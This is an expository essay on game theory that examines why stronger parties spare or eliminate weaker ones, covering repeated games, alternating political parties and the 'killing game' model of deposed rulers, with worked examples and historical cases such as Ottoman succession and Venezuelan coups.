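# When the stronger spare the weaker: restraint, elimination and future reciprocity in game theory

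## Why repeated play alone does not protect a party that can be destroyed

In game theory, restraint is a stronger party's choice not to eliminate a weaker one when it could. Elimination means permanent removal from the game through death, conquest or bankruptcy, after which a party can no longer reward or punish anyone. A government that could outlaw the opposition can choose restraint or elimination, as can a usurper who holds the old king prisoner or a firm with enough cash to bankrupt its only competitor. Many of them hold back, and a common explanation is future reciprocity, the treatment a party expects to receive later because of how it treats others now. A party that is strong today may become weak and then want mercy, allies or a good record.

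That explanation usually relies on the theory of repeated games, in which players meet over many periods and can condition their moves on what happened before. The theory shows how selfish players can come to treat each other decently, but its standard results assume that an injured player will still be there in the next period. A party that faces elimination may not be.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

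In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) used payoffs that are now standard. If both players cooperate, each gets the reward R = 3, and if both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet once both defect, and each gets 1 when each could have had 3.

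Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if the parties do not know in advance how many rounds there will be. If they know the number, both defect in the last round because there is no future to influence. Both foresee this in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

It also needs players who care about later payoffs. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff next period is worth today, and a patient player has a high δ. Axelrod used δ to account for both impatience and the chance that the players never meet again because one of them moves away, dies or goes bankrupt. A payoff of 1 in every period is then worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

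Now let both players follow the rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns R/(1 − δ). A player who defects today earns T once and P ever after, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sums by (1 − δ) turns them into per-period averages, and cooperation holds if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

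With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, works through the same example and then increases the temptation payoff from 5 to 10, which raises the threshold to 7/9.

The threat behind this result is credible. Once both players expect defection forever, a player who returns to cooperating alone gets 0 in that period instead of the 1 from defecting. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, checks every possible history of a game with slightly different payoffs and finds that grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point of the game. However, Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, notes that if the players' discount factors differ, each player's own factor has to pass the threshold. A weak party's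 patience therefore does not restrain an impatient strong one.

The folk theorem generalises this by showing that sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, concludes that since practically any behaviour can be an equilibrium, showing that some particular behaviour is one proves very little. The more urgent difficulty for a weak party is that Rasmusen defines repeated games as those in which players make the same decision in the same environment again and again, and a game in which one player can kill the other does not fit that definition.

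### What changes when one player can remove the other

Axelrod explicitly assumes in his basic model that there is "no way to eliminate the other player or run away from the interaction". Players may die or go bankrupt by accident, which is one reason the future counts for less, but no player can choose to make this happen to another.

Suppose the stronger player can. It attacks while the weaker one is cooperating, earns T in that period, and then lives alone on some payoff M in every later period. M replaces P in the earlier condition, and the stronger player spares the weaker one only if

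R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δM.

If M = 2, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so the stronger player shows restraint when δ is at least 2/3. This requires more patience than the ordinary game, but the logic is the same. If M = 4, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − δ, which requires a discount factor of at least 2. Since a discount factor cannot exceed 1, the stronger player eliminates the weaker one no matter how much it values future payoffs.

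The table gives the threshold for several values of M and the total gain from eliminating at two levels of patience. A positive gain means that the stronger party does better by eliminating the weaker one.

| Survivor's payoff M | Spares the weaker player from | Total gain at δ = 0.5 | Total gain at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | δ = 2/5 | −1 | −25 |
| 1 | δ = 1/2 | 0 | −16 |
| 2 | δ = 2/3 | 1 | −7 |
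| 3 | never | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | never | 3 | 11 |

Patience discourages a player from killing its partner if M is below R, but encourages it if M is above R, because the extra income from being alone then arrives in every future period. This is consistent with the folk theorem, which covers only outcomes that give each player more than the others can force on it. A very patient player that can remove its opponent at will can secure close to M per period by doing so, which is more than it would get from peaceful cooperation if M exceeds R.

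Cooperation unravels when both players know which round is the last, and a player who can eliminate the other can make any round the last.

*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) builds a fuller model on this idea. Two adversaries compete for a prize in every period. They can divide it peacefully, but both must then keep paying for arms because neither can bind itself to a promise to disarm that it would later prefer to break, which is called a commitment problem. If they fight instead, part of the prize is destroyed once, after which the winner takes all of it forever and needs no more arms, while the loser drops out. McBride and Skaperdas look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on a short list of current facts, called the state. Let D be the value that a fight destroys and E the two sides'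 combined arms spending per period. The adversaries fight whenever the discount factor is above D/(D + E), so patience above the threshold brings war, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it brings cooperation.

They then tested the prediction on 72 people from a student subject pool in Los Angeles. In each round, pairs could "split" 100 points or "flip" a coin for them. After fees, a split gave each player 20 points per round. The winner of a flip got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 and then got nothing. With these numbers, the threshold chance of another round is 1/3. Subjects chose to flip 27% of the time when that chance was 0, 63% when it was 0.5 and 66% when it was 0.75. The effect runs the other way in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* reports laboratory games with the same three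 probabilities, in which a longer future significantly reduced opportunism.

The experiment is good evidence that people notice the value of a permanent win, but weaker evidence about restraint. Each pair chose once, and a split in the first round held for the rest of the match, so nobody could build trust or respond to a betrayal. The odds were also even, whereas a party deciding whether to spare a weaker one usually expects to win. The theoretical result, however, does not depend on a single model. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, had already found in a different model of conflict over time that waste rises as the agents value the future more, and economists have proved for firms that permanent exit can destroy cooperation.

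### Who is left to respond

The dead do not retaliate. If fear of a response is what stays the stronger party's hand, the response has to come from someone else. Axelrod's basic model has no room for such a person either, since the players know only the history of their own dealings and cannot watch each other with third parties. Outside the model there are several candidates:

- A surviving rival may take the elimination as a warning and arm against the eliminator, or refuse to deal with it.
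- An ally who would be next may desert before its turn comes.
- A successor, whether the victim's heir or the next holder of the eliminator's own office, may treat the eliminator as it treated the victim.
- A later and stronger party, perhaps one that nobody has met yet, may judge the eliminator by its record.

Whether the ally is safe depends on what would happen after the first expulsion. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself secure against further expulsions. Any faction that could carry out a purge then has reason to fear the next one, which can protect members who cannot retaliate.

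The elimination inequality shows how strong the outside response has to be. With M = 4, the stronger party never spares the weaker one if no outsider responds. If a third party might step in next period and hold the eliminator to zero from then on, restraint becomes possible only when the probability of this is above 1/4. At 1/2, the eliminator's expected payoff after elimination falls to 2 per period, and it spares the weaker party if its discount factor δ is at least 2/3. A response that is certain but slow can also support restraint if the stronger party is patient enough. If the eliminator would get ten periods at 4 before anyone stopped it, it holds back only when δ is at least about 0.89.

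It is harder to know whether a third party will punish the eliminator. Punishing takes resources and cannot bring the victim back. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the third party must find it worthwhile to act when the time comes, whether for its own safety or profit or because others would punish it for standing by. For games with three or more players, Rasmusen adds to the folk theorem the condition that players' payoffs must differ enough for some of them to punish an offender without punishing themselves. A rival that depends on the eliminator for trade or protection may be unable to punish it without hurting itself.

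In a power reversal, the weaker party becomes the stronger one. If it survives until then, it can reward good treatment or retaliate for bad. But the stronger party can also foresee the reversal, and eliminating the weaker party is one way to prevent it. Expecting a reversal may therefore lead the stronger party to spare the weaker one or to eliminate it, depending largely on whether anyone else will also be able to respond to its treatment of the weaker party.

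### Reasons to spare that are not reciprocity

Stronger parties also spare weaker ones for reasons that don't depend on how anyone might later respond. A rough way to distinguish these reasons from reciprocity is to ask whether the stronger party would still hold back if it could kill in perfect secrecy. Reciprocity would give it no reason to, since nobody would know whom to punish, but the other motives would still apply.

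The stronger party may spare the weaker simply because it is useful alive. Axelrod remarks in an endnote that exploiting even a player who cannot retaliate might not be worthwhile if it destroys a source of future gains. *A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) models two individuals who face the same danger repeatedly. If one dies, the other must face it alone. Neither can react to what its partner did, so retaliation is impossible. Cooperation still does better over enough rounds if two cooperators together have a higher probability of surviving than any other pair or any loner. Such usefulness lowers M, but it protects the weaker party better against being killed than against being cheated. In the table's first row, where the survivor earns nothing, a player with a discount factor of 0.45 would not kill its partner but would still cheat it.

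Tribute changes the other side of the inequality by raising what the stronger party earns while the weaker one lives. The economist Mancur Olson called a ruler who settles down and taxes the same people every year a "stationary bandit", in contrast to a roving bandit, who takes everything and leaves. If the weaker player hands over half its income each period, 1.5 of its 3 points, the stronger one earns 4.5 in peace against 4 alone, and restraint becomes possible once δ reaches 1/2. The weaker player has to keep paying for this restraint to last.

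A stronger player may also hold back because it would lose too much by fighting. This protects the weak best against impatient players, whereas reciprocity protects them best against patient ones. With M = 4, a one-off loss of just over 3 points deters a player whose discount factor is 0.5, but deterring one whose discount factor is 0.9 takes a loss of more than 11, because a patient winner gives more weight to the later years in which it recovers the loss.

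Sympathy needs no separate term in the calculation because Axelrod's payoffs already include whatever concern each player has for the other. A ruler who would hate himself for a massacre therefore has a lower M than one who would not. Hobbes and Hume both considered people who can never retaliate. They may have little to rely on except the stronger party's sympathy if no third party will act for them.

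## Political parties that alternate in office

A governing party that loses an election usually survives as the opposition and may return to government a few years later. Those it mistreated while in office are also still there and can respond themselves, without relying on an outsider. This makes party politics a favourable case for future reciprocity.

### Compromise on policy

A party that cares about policy would like to promise moderation, win the election and then govern as it pleases. Alesina (1988) studied this problem for two parties with different ideal policies in *Credibility and policy convergence in a two-party system with rational voters*. The winner of each election chooses policy alone, and nothing binds it to its promises. In *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, Alesina and Spear (1987) explain that a winner with no stake in the future follows its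 ideal policy, even if it cares far more about winning than about policy. Voters expect this, so moderate promises gain no votes. Policy then swings between the two parties' ideal policies, although both parties would prefer a steadier policy.

Parties that expect to face each other indefinitely can do better. Suppose their ideal policies lie at 0 and 1 on a line, each party's loss is the squared distance between its ideal and the actual policy, and each wins half the elections. If both govern at their ideals, a party loses nothing in office and 1 in opposition, or 1/2 on average. If both govern at the midpoint, each loses 1/4 in every period. A governing party that switches to its ideal saves 1/4 today, but its rival will do the same on returning to office, so the first party's expected loss rises by 1/4 in every later period. A governing party therefore keeps to the midpoint if δ is at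 least 1/2.

This treats a party as a single player that lives forever, but the politicians who govern retire. A president limited to one term is in the same position as a player in the last round of a game of known length. Alesina and Spear suggest that younger politicians in the president's party could compensate her for giving up her ideal policy, since they still have to win elections and benefit if voters expect moderation. But a young politician will do this only if she expects her successors in the party to compensate her in turn. Without that expectation, presidents go back to their ideal policies, and reciprocity between the parties breaks down.

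Voters can also punish the party in office. In the lecture notes *Political Compromise*, Acemoglu (2017) describes voters who keep electing party A as long as it governs from the centre and switch permanently to party B if it does not. If A's ideal policy lies 3 units to one side of the centre and B's lies 1 unit to the other, A stays moderate when δ is at least 9/16. If B's ideal lies 2 units away, δ only needs to be at least 9/25. A more extreme rival makes losing office worse for A, which gives A more reason to stay moderate.

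### A worked example

The effect of turnover is easier to see when two parties divide public money. In each period, the party in office decides how to split one unit between them. It stays in office for the next period with probability s, however it divides the money. A party's utility is the square root of its share, so it gets a utility of about 0.707 from half the money and 1 from all of it. Each incumbent splits the money equally until one takes everything, and after that every incumbent takes everything.

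Let V be the value of being in office once sharing has ended, and W the value of being in opposition. Then

V = 1 + δ[sV + (1 − s)W] and W = δ[sW + (1 − s)V].

Adding the two equations gives V + W = 1/(1 − δ), since one party or the other gets a utility of 1 in every period. Subtracting the second from the first gives V − W = 1/(1 − δ(2s − 1)). Half the sum of these two results is the value of a grab:

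V = ½[1/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ(2s − 1))].

A party that goes on sharing earns 0.707/(1 − δ). Setting this at or above V and multiplying both sides by 2(1 − δ) gives the condition for equal sharing:

(1 − δ)/(1 − δ(2s − 1)) ≤ 0.414.

The table shows how patient the parties must be for this. The last column shows what a party with a discount factor of 0.8 gets per period from a grab, compared with 0.71 from sharing.

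| Chance of keeping office, s | Equal sharing holds from | Value of a grab at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | δ = 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | δ = 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | δ = 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | δ = 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 | never | 1.00 |

A party that shares gets the same income in office and in opposition, so its income doesn't depend on how often power changes hands. Turnover matters a lot to a party that grabs, because it will have a high income only while it is in office. Frequent turnover makes restraint easier because a party that grabs is punished sooner. The threat to stop sharing is credible, since a government that shared alone after cooperation broke down would give money away and get nothing in return.

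The top row separates the effect of turnover from the effect of uncertainty. If s is 0, the parties swap places every period and everybody knows it, yet sharing requires less patience than when a coin toss decides who governs. The high chance of losing office restrains the incumbent, and certainty would restrain it even more.

The example depends on the square root. If utility were equal to the share, the parties would never share equally at any discount factor below 1, because a party that grabbed everything would get a full unit today and still expect at least nearly half of the later money. Equal sharing requires either that the parties prefer a steady half to alternating between everything and nothing, or that a breakdown destroys something they value.

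### Why secure rulers have less reason to share

In *Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011), several groups first decide how much to work, and the group in power then divides the total output. If it takes everything, it is rich for one period. But in the harshest equilibrium, the groups out of power then stop working because they expect to receive nothing, and each later ruler has only its own output to live on.

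Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem covers arrangements without waste, in which each group works and consumes the same amount whoever is in power. They prove that fewer of these arrangements can survive as the probability of staying in power rises. The proof follows the example above. The value of steady sharing doesn't depend on the rate of turnover, but a grab is worth more to a group that will probably still be in power tomorrow.

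This contradicts the usual lesson of Olson's stationary bandit, who taxes moderately because he will be there to collect next year. On that view, a ruler who keeps power with probability s should value the next period at only δs, so he takes more now when his hold on power is less secure. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that this would follow only if nobody could reward or punish a ruler after he lost power. A social group that leaves government still works, consumes and pays taxes, and the next government can treat it well or badly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens to former rulers, and Olson's reasoning fits a ruler who leaves for good better than a party that goes into opposition.

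Acemoglu and colleagues also compare cases in which whichever of two groups holds power keeps it with probability 0.9 or 0.6. At the discount factor they use, only the equal arrangement survives at 0.9, while some unequal arrangements also survive at 0.6. Before they know who will rule first, both groups prefer more turnover, but a group that already holds power may not. Greater security helps a ruling group that gets little under the arrangement, because it can demand more in return for not grabbing. It can hurt a ruling group that gets a lot, because its rival will be just as secure after taking over and will demand more then. For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues do not expect societies to move naturally towards more frequent turnover.

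When the groups are too impatient for any efficient arrangement, the best they can do is have those out of power produce less than the efficient amount, which leaves the ruler less to seize. This form of restraint is inefficient, and in practice it may look like high taxes on whoever is out of power.

However, a long period in office is not necessarily a bad sign. In the 2009 working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues note that waste falls over time when one group happens to stay in power longer. The theorem concerns a group's chance of keeping power, which can be low even if the group has been lucky for years.

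### Parties of unequal strength

Real governments may win by a landslide or by a handful of seats. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, model two parties dividing a fixed amount in every period, with the party in power making the final decision. Each party's strength changes at random, and its current strength affects its later chances. They look for the most efficient divisions that neither party would want to break.

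The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that the governing party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it was even stronger earlier in the same spell in power. Suppose a party enters office with 55% of the seats, rises to 70% and then falls back to 55%. At its peak it has the most to gain from taking more than its agreed share, so its rival must concede more to keep it cooperating. When it weakens again, it can keep the better terms because the rival is still out of office and has no new threat to force a change. Two governments with the same majority may therefore treat the opposition differently under the same kind of bargain.

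Dixit and colleagues also find that supermajority requirements, which stop a government with a bare majority from acting alone, can reduce compromise. The worked example suggests one possible reason. If the constitution reserves a tenth of the money for the opposition whatever the government does, then after a breakdown a party in opposition gets a utility of 0.32 instead of 0, while a party in office gets 0.95. With s at 0.5, equal sharing now requires a discount factor of 0.76, up from 0.59. The guarantee protects the opposition from impatient governments, but it also weakens the punishment that led more patient ones to share equally.

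Patience can also work against compromise. *On Dynamic Compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2009) describes a compromise among legislators that exists only when they discount the future neither too little nor too much. The range of discount factors that supports it widens as the legislature grows.

### A party that can change the rules

So far the incumbent has had no influence over s. Now suppose that a government can take all the money and also ban the opposition or rig every later election. It would then earn 1 per period forever, compared with 0.707 from sharing, and no discount factor below 1 would make it share. This is the elimination problem from the previous section with M above R. Even if the opposition's members survive, they can never return to office to punish the government.

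Suppose a government that grabs the money also gets one chance to rewrite the rules. It succeeds with probability q, and ordinary turnover continues if it fails. At δ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, equal sharing survives only if q is no higher than about 35%. The limit is lower when turnover is less frequent, falling to about 9% if incumbents already keep office nine times in ten. If q is above 41%, equal sharing fails at any rate of turnover, however patient the parties are.

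Frequent turnover can also give an incumbent more to gain from abolishing elections. Once the parties have stopped sharing, an incumbent with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 0.45 per period from permanent office if s, its chance of keeping office each period, is 0.5, but only 0.32 if s is 0.9. Firms that can bankrupt a rival before it grows and declining states that consider a preventive war have a similar incentive.

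Acemoglu similarly warns in his lecture notes that making rulers longer-lived or more forward-looking is not a good thing if they can manipulate politics to stay in power. In *Political Economy in a Changing World*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2015) study societies in which radical groups may seize power at random. They identify conditions under which this danger leads those in power to repress groups that are less radical than the ones they fear. The prospect of losing power leads to repression here because the rulers can still decide who has political rights.

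I would put the dividing line at whether the opposition, or somebody acting for it, can respond before the new rules take effect.

### Evidence from governments

The theory predicts more independent courts where parties alternate in office. A government that expects to be in opposition soon has reason to want judges who will protect the opposition, while one that expects to keep winning has more reason to want obedient judges.

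A correlation of this kind across countries would be only moderate evidence. Independent courts can cause turnover by keeping elections fair. A government about to lose office might also fill the courts with allies and then make them hard to remove, which looks like restraint but extends its influence. The evidence would be stronger if the same government loosened its control over judges as its electoral prospects worsened, and its successor did not interfere with them.

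Acemoglu points to Mobutu in Zaire, Mugabe in Zimbabwe and the Duvaliers in Haiti as autocrats who held power for a long time and were among the most kleptocratic. These cases count against the idea that a long stay in power is enough to produce restraint. But they are a few selected examples, and stealing may have helped these rulers stay in power by giving them money to pay supporters.

Acemoglu also discusses evidence that supports Olson. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied armed groups in eastern Congo when the price of coltan, a metal ore, rose sharply. Coltan is harder to hide than gold and therefore easier to tax, so the price rise should have made groups that hoped to settle and collect taxes more eager to hold coltan sites. Attempted conquests fit this prediction. Acemoglu objects that the groups may simply have wanted more loot, and the attempts alone do not show how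 they treated people afterwards.

Evidence from democracies suggests that alternation does not by itself produce full compromise. Alesina (1988), in *Macroeconomics and Politics*, reports that tests on post-war American data do not reject a model in which two parties with different economic goals pursue different policies in office. This is consistent with partial compromise, since the parties might have differed more without the prospect of losing power. Alesina also warns that infrequent changes of government leave few observations, and that researchers have to assume what each party wants before they can test how far it has compromised.

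## Deposed rulers who may return to power

A party that loses an election keeps its members, its voters and its right to stand again, but a ruler who loses a coup or a civil war keeps only what the winner lets him keep. He may gather supporters and retake the throne if the winner spares him. Only others can punish the winner for killing him.

In *The Killing Game*, Egorov and Sonin (2005) propose that the next rival for the throne punishes the killer. The rival need not have known the victim or care about him. He acts because letting the killer live would endanger his own life.

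### How the game works

In the two economists' 2015 version, a ruler faces at most one rival in each period. They fight, and the ruler wins with probability p. The winner gets Y from ruling for that period and decides whether to execute or spare the loser. A loser who is spared gets nothing in that period but fights for the throne again in the next. A loser who is executed loses D, as well as everything he might have gained by returning. After an execution, a new rival appears in each later period only with probability μ, so the winner may rule unchallenged for a time. Everyone has the same discount factor, written β in this model.

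A ruler who executes a defeated rival gives later opponents more reason to execute him. Suppose that ruler A executes his rival and later loses to B. If B spares A, A may win back the throne and decide B's fate. A has killed once and has little left to lose by killing again, so B expects A to kill him and executes A first. A could foresee this when deciding whether to execute his own rival. If A had spared that rival, B would have had less to fear from A and less reason to kill him.

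Egorov and Sonin illustrate the winner's fear with the execution of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian communist leader. The army captured him in December 1989 and shot him three days later, after a two-hour trial. The general who supervised the trial testified in 1995 that the choice had been "either them, or us". He had an obvious interest in describing the killing as self-defence, but the reasoning he gave is the same as B's in the game.

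Economists usually model reputation by assuming that people are unsure of someone's character and learn about it from his conduct. In this model, the players are all alike and know each other's payoffs, so they learn nothing about a ruler's character from his record of executions. The record matters only because they expect a ruler who has killed to kill again. That expectation is correct, because a ruler who knows that nobody will spare him has no reason to spare others.

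### When sparing pays

Suppose first that every winner spares every loser. Let V(0) be the value of winning a fight and L the value of losing one, where the zero indicates that killing carries no moral cost of its own. These match the values of office and opposition for two parties that have stopped sharing, with Y in place of the public money and p in place of s, so

V(0) = (Y/2)[1/(1 − β) + 1/(1 − β(2p − 1))].

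With β = 0.9, p = 0.5 and Y = 1, V(0) is 5.5 and L is 4.5. Losing the throne leaves a ruler only 1 worse off, because he has an even chance of regaining it in the next period.

Now let Z(0) be the value of winning for a ruler who executes every rival and whom any victor will execute in turn. He faces a fight with probability μ and loses it with probability 1 − p, in which case he forfeits both the throne and his life:

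Z(0) = Y + β[Z(0) − μ(1 − p)(Z(0) + D)].

Solving for Z(0) gives

Z(0) = [Y − βμ(1 − p)D]/[1 − β + βμ(1 − p)].

A winner with a clean record spares a loser with a clean record if V(0) is at least Z(0). After some algebra, this condition becomes

μ(V(0) + D) ≥ V(0) − L.

The left-hand side is what a killer loses if defeated, multiplied by the probability that he has to fight. The right-hand side is what a merciful ruler loses if defeated, with no such multiplier because he fights in every period. With the numbers above, the condition is μ(5.5 + D) ≥ 1. If μ is 0.1, sparing requires D to be at least 4.5, so death has to be at least as bad as losing 4.5 periods of rule, on top of the lost chance of returning. If μ is 0.2, sparing is possible at any D, because the loss of future reigns is a sufficient deterrent.

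The next table gives the smallest D that makes sparing possible at other values, again with β = 0.9 and Y = 1.

| Ruler's chance of winning a fight, p | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 | any |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 | any |
| 0.7 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 64.6 | 28.9 | 11.1 |

Mercy is easier to sustain where new rivals appear often, because killing one of them then achieves little. Not knowing who will challenge him next does not weaken a ruler's restraint, as long as he expects that somebody will. His restraint would be weaker if he could identify all his future rivals and kill them.

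Insecurity also encourages restraint, as it did for parties dividing public money. A ruler who wins nine fights in ten is rarely at a victor's mercy, and a throne is hard to regain once lost, so he will kill defeated rivals unless he is very afraid of being executed himself.

Patience also favours sparing here. At p = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.5 spares only if D is at least 8.5, while one with a discount factor of 0.95 can spare at any D. In the first section's elimination game, patience made killing more attractive whenever the survivor was better off alone. The results differ because new rivals can appear here. If they could not, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 10 from killing and 5.5 from sparing, and he would kill at any discount factor below 1. For any μ above zero, a sufficiently patient ruler prefers the arrangement in which losers are spared,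 because he will eventually lose a fight and wants to survive it.

The value of killing a rival depends heavily on how long it keeps the throne safe. In the 2005 draft, a new rival arrived after two periods at the latest, so an execution gave the winner at most one quiet period. Under that rule and with the same numbers, killing is never worth more than 3.2 to a winner who could have had 5.5, even if μ is zero. Killing would be worth more to a ruler who could remove the only plausible claimant for a generation.

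### Why the killing equilibrium always exists

The condition above shows when sparing can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will spare. If a ruler expects every future victor to execute him whatever he does, sparing a rival won't protect him, while executing the rival still brings a period of quiet. He therefore kills, and his successors do the same for the same reason.

When μ = 0.2 and D = 4.5, sparing is well within the possible range. If everybody kills, winning is worth 3.1 instead of 5.5. But a single winner who spared his rival in the hope of starting a better custom would get only 0.4, because the rival would return in the next period, win half the time, and then execute him. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on authoritarian rule, also conclude that a ruler who takes over from a bloody one cannot switch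 to the peaceful path alone, even though he knows he would be better off on it.

The threat to execute killers is credible even where sparing is the custom. Suppose that μ is 0.1 and D is 4.5, and that B has just beaten A, who has executed a rival before. B gets 5.5 by executing A, but only about 1.5 by sparing him for one more fight and meaning to execute him after that. Executing A gives B a record too, so whoever beats B will execute him for the same reason. Future reciprocity therefore deters the first killing, but it also makes a return to sparing very hard once someone has killed, since each punisher must be punished in turn.

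### Rulers with more than one execution on their record

Egorov and Sonin describe each fight by a pair of numbers, (m, n), where m is the number of people the winner has executed while in power and n is the number the loser has executed. At least one of these numbers is always zero, because a ruler who executes his opponent next faces a newcomer, who has executed no one. Players may consider these numbers but nothing else that happened earlier.

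According to Egorov and Sonin's survey, most models of authoritarian politics since 2001 have used strategies that depend only on current economic and political conditions. Under such strategies, a ruler's past cannot affect how his successor treats him. If strategies could depend on the whole of history, the folk theorem would allow almost any outcome. Counting executions is a compromise that takes a little history into account while still ruling out most outcomes.

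The strategy in the worked example is a talion law, or an eye for an eye. Winners who have never executed anyone spare losers who haven't either, and execute those who have. In other equilibria, a ruler may be forgiven his first execution, or his first three, though each one slightly raises his risk of being executed when he falls. An equilibrium's maximum tolerance is the largest number of executions a ruler can have ordered and still have some chance of mercy. Once he exceeds that number, another killing cannot make his position worse, so he executes every rival he defeats.

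Egorov and Sonin find that this number is always finite. Roughly, this is because each execution has to raise the ruler's risk of death by enough to outweigh the quiet it would bring him, and death becomes certain after a limited number of such increases. The influences that make sparing possible also raise the maximum tolerance. It is higher if new rivals appear quickly after an execution and if death is worse for the ruler, and lower if the incumbent usually wins or if ruling is more valuable.

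They also discard equilibria in which a ruler could improve his chance of mercy by killing more people. Rulers would then commit murders just to look cruel. This is easy to do because a ruler can always kill someone, whereas it is hard to pretend to have been merciful.

The count also does not distinguish between executing a harmless rival and executing a mass murderer, and this omission may matter more. If successors could tell the two apart, B could execute the killer A, keep a good reputation and end the chain there. They would need some public way to tell a justified execution from a convenient one, and the two-hour trial in Romania suggests that a winner can easily make an execution look justified.

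### Dynasties and military strongmen

The theory predicts that winners will kill more often where few people could become ruler. In a dynasty, only a few relatives can claim the throne, so killing one of them removes a large share of the future danger. A prince also cannot credibly promise to retire. Egorov and Sonin explain in the survey that a loser might gladly give up his claim in exchange for his life, but he cannot give up a claim that comes from birth or from God. In a military dictatorship, the pool of possible rulers is much wider because any ambitious colonel may take power, so killing one rival removes less of the danger.

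*The Killing Game* illustrates this contrast by comparing the Ottoman dynasty from 1281 to 1922 with the military rulers of Venezuela from 1830 to 1964. In Venezuela, Egorov and Sonin count 56 changes of leader and 14 comebacks by 10 former leaders, and they report no political executions. But their later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), dates the same 56 changes to the years from 1830 to 1910. That paper adds Mexico, where 17 of the 54 nineteenth-century leaders held office more than once and General Santa Anna returned to power at least five times, mostly in an era of military coups.

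Mexicans also shot three former heads of state in the nineteenth century: Agustín de Iturbide in 1824, Vicente Guerrero in 1831 and the emperor Maximilian in 1867. Comebacks alone therefore do not show that a country has settled on mercy. Guerrero's case is hard to reconcile with a strict talion law. Anastasio Bustamante's government executed him, yet when Bustamante lost power the following year, his enemies let him go into exile, and by 1837 he was president again. A maximum tolerance of one or more would accommodate this, but the explanation is weaker if the tolerance is chosen after the outcome is known.

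For long periods of Ottoman history, new sultans had their brothers killed, and one episode in 1808 closely follows the logic of the game. Rebels had deposed Selim III the year before and put Mustafa IV on the throne. When an army approached the capital to restore Selim, Mustafa ordered the deaths of both Selim and his own brother Mahmud. Selim was killed, but Mahmud escaped, and the army made him sultan. Mahmud spared Mustafa for a few months, then had him killed when a revolt threatened to restore him. Mahmud was now the last adult male of the dynasty, so rebels had no one to replace him with, and he reigned for another three decades. In terms of the model, he had pushed μ close to zero and left nobody in the family who could punish him.

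Ottoman practice also changed over time, which a single equilibrium doesn't capture. From the seventeenth century, sultans more often confined their male relatives to the palace than killed them. A confined brother was still dangerous, as Mustafa found, but he could not raise an army by himself. The game doesn't include the option of locking up a loser securely.

For the period after 1945, Egorov and Sonin list countries where at least two fallen leaders were killed within fifty years: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Iraq, Nigeria, the Comoros and Liberia, with 16 deaths in total. Some of these deaths fit the idea that executions follow one another. In Liberia, soldiers killed William Tolbert in the 1980 coup that brought Samuel Doe to power, and rebels killed Doe ten years later. Others fit less well. Two of the three Iraqi victims, King Faisal II and his prime minister, died in the same revolution.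 In Afghanistan, Soviet troops killed Hafizullah Amin, who was no threat to the Soviet leaders' own hold on power.

The list also omits countries that killed one leader and then stopped, so it cannot show whether one killing makes another more likely. Egorov and Sonin chose the Ottoman and Venezuelan cases to illustrate two kinds of succession, and the cases differ in religion, century, wealth and much else besides the number of claimants.

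Truncation is another problem, which the 2015 version acknowledges. Many rulers' records end before the event of interest. A tyrant who dies naturally in power leaves no evidence of how a successor would have treated him, and a deposed ruler whom the winner executes leaves no evidence of whether he would have returned. Rulers who killed every plausible rival may be overrepresented among those who died naturally in power. If so, the known fates of bloody rulers under their successors would make killing look more dangerous than it was.

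Larger datasets on succession mostly concern outcomes other than the fate of deposed rulers. Egorov and Sonin's survey cites a study by Kokkonen and Sundell of 961 monarchs who ruled in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, which argues that giving the throne to the eldest son helped to build a strong state. The survey also cites Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found fewer coups against Danish monarchs once the succession became automatic. These results are compatible with the theory, because a fixed order of succession can make fights for the throne rarer while leaving the loser of each fight in greater danger, since everybody knows whose death would clear the way to the throne.

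The survey also cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who left office between 1945 and 2002 fell to a coup. This bears on the model because it means that most dictators lose power to people who served under them, and these victors usually have the former ruler within reach when they decide what to do with him.

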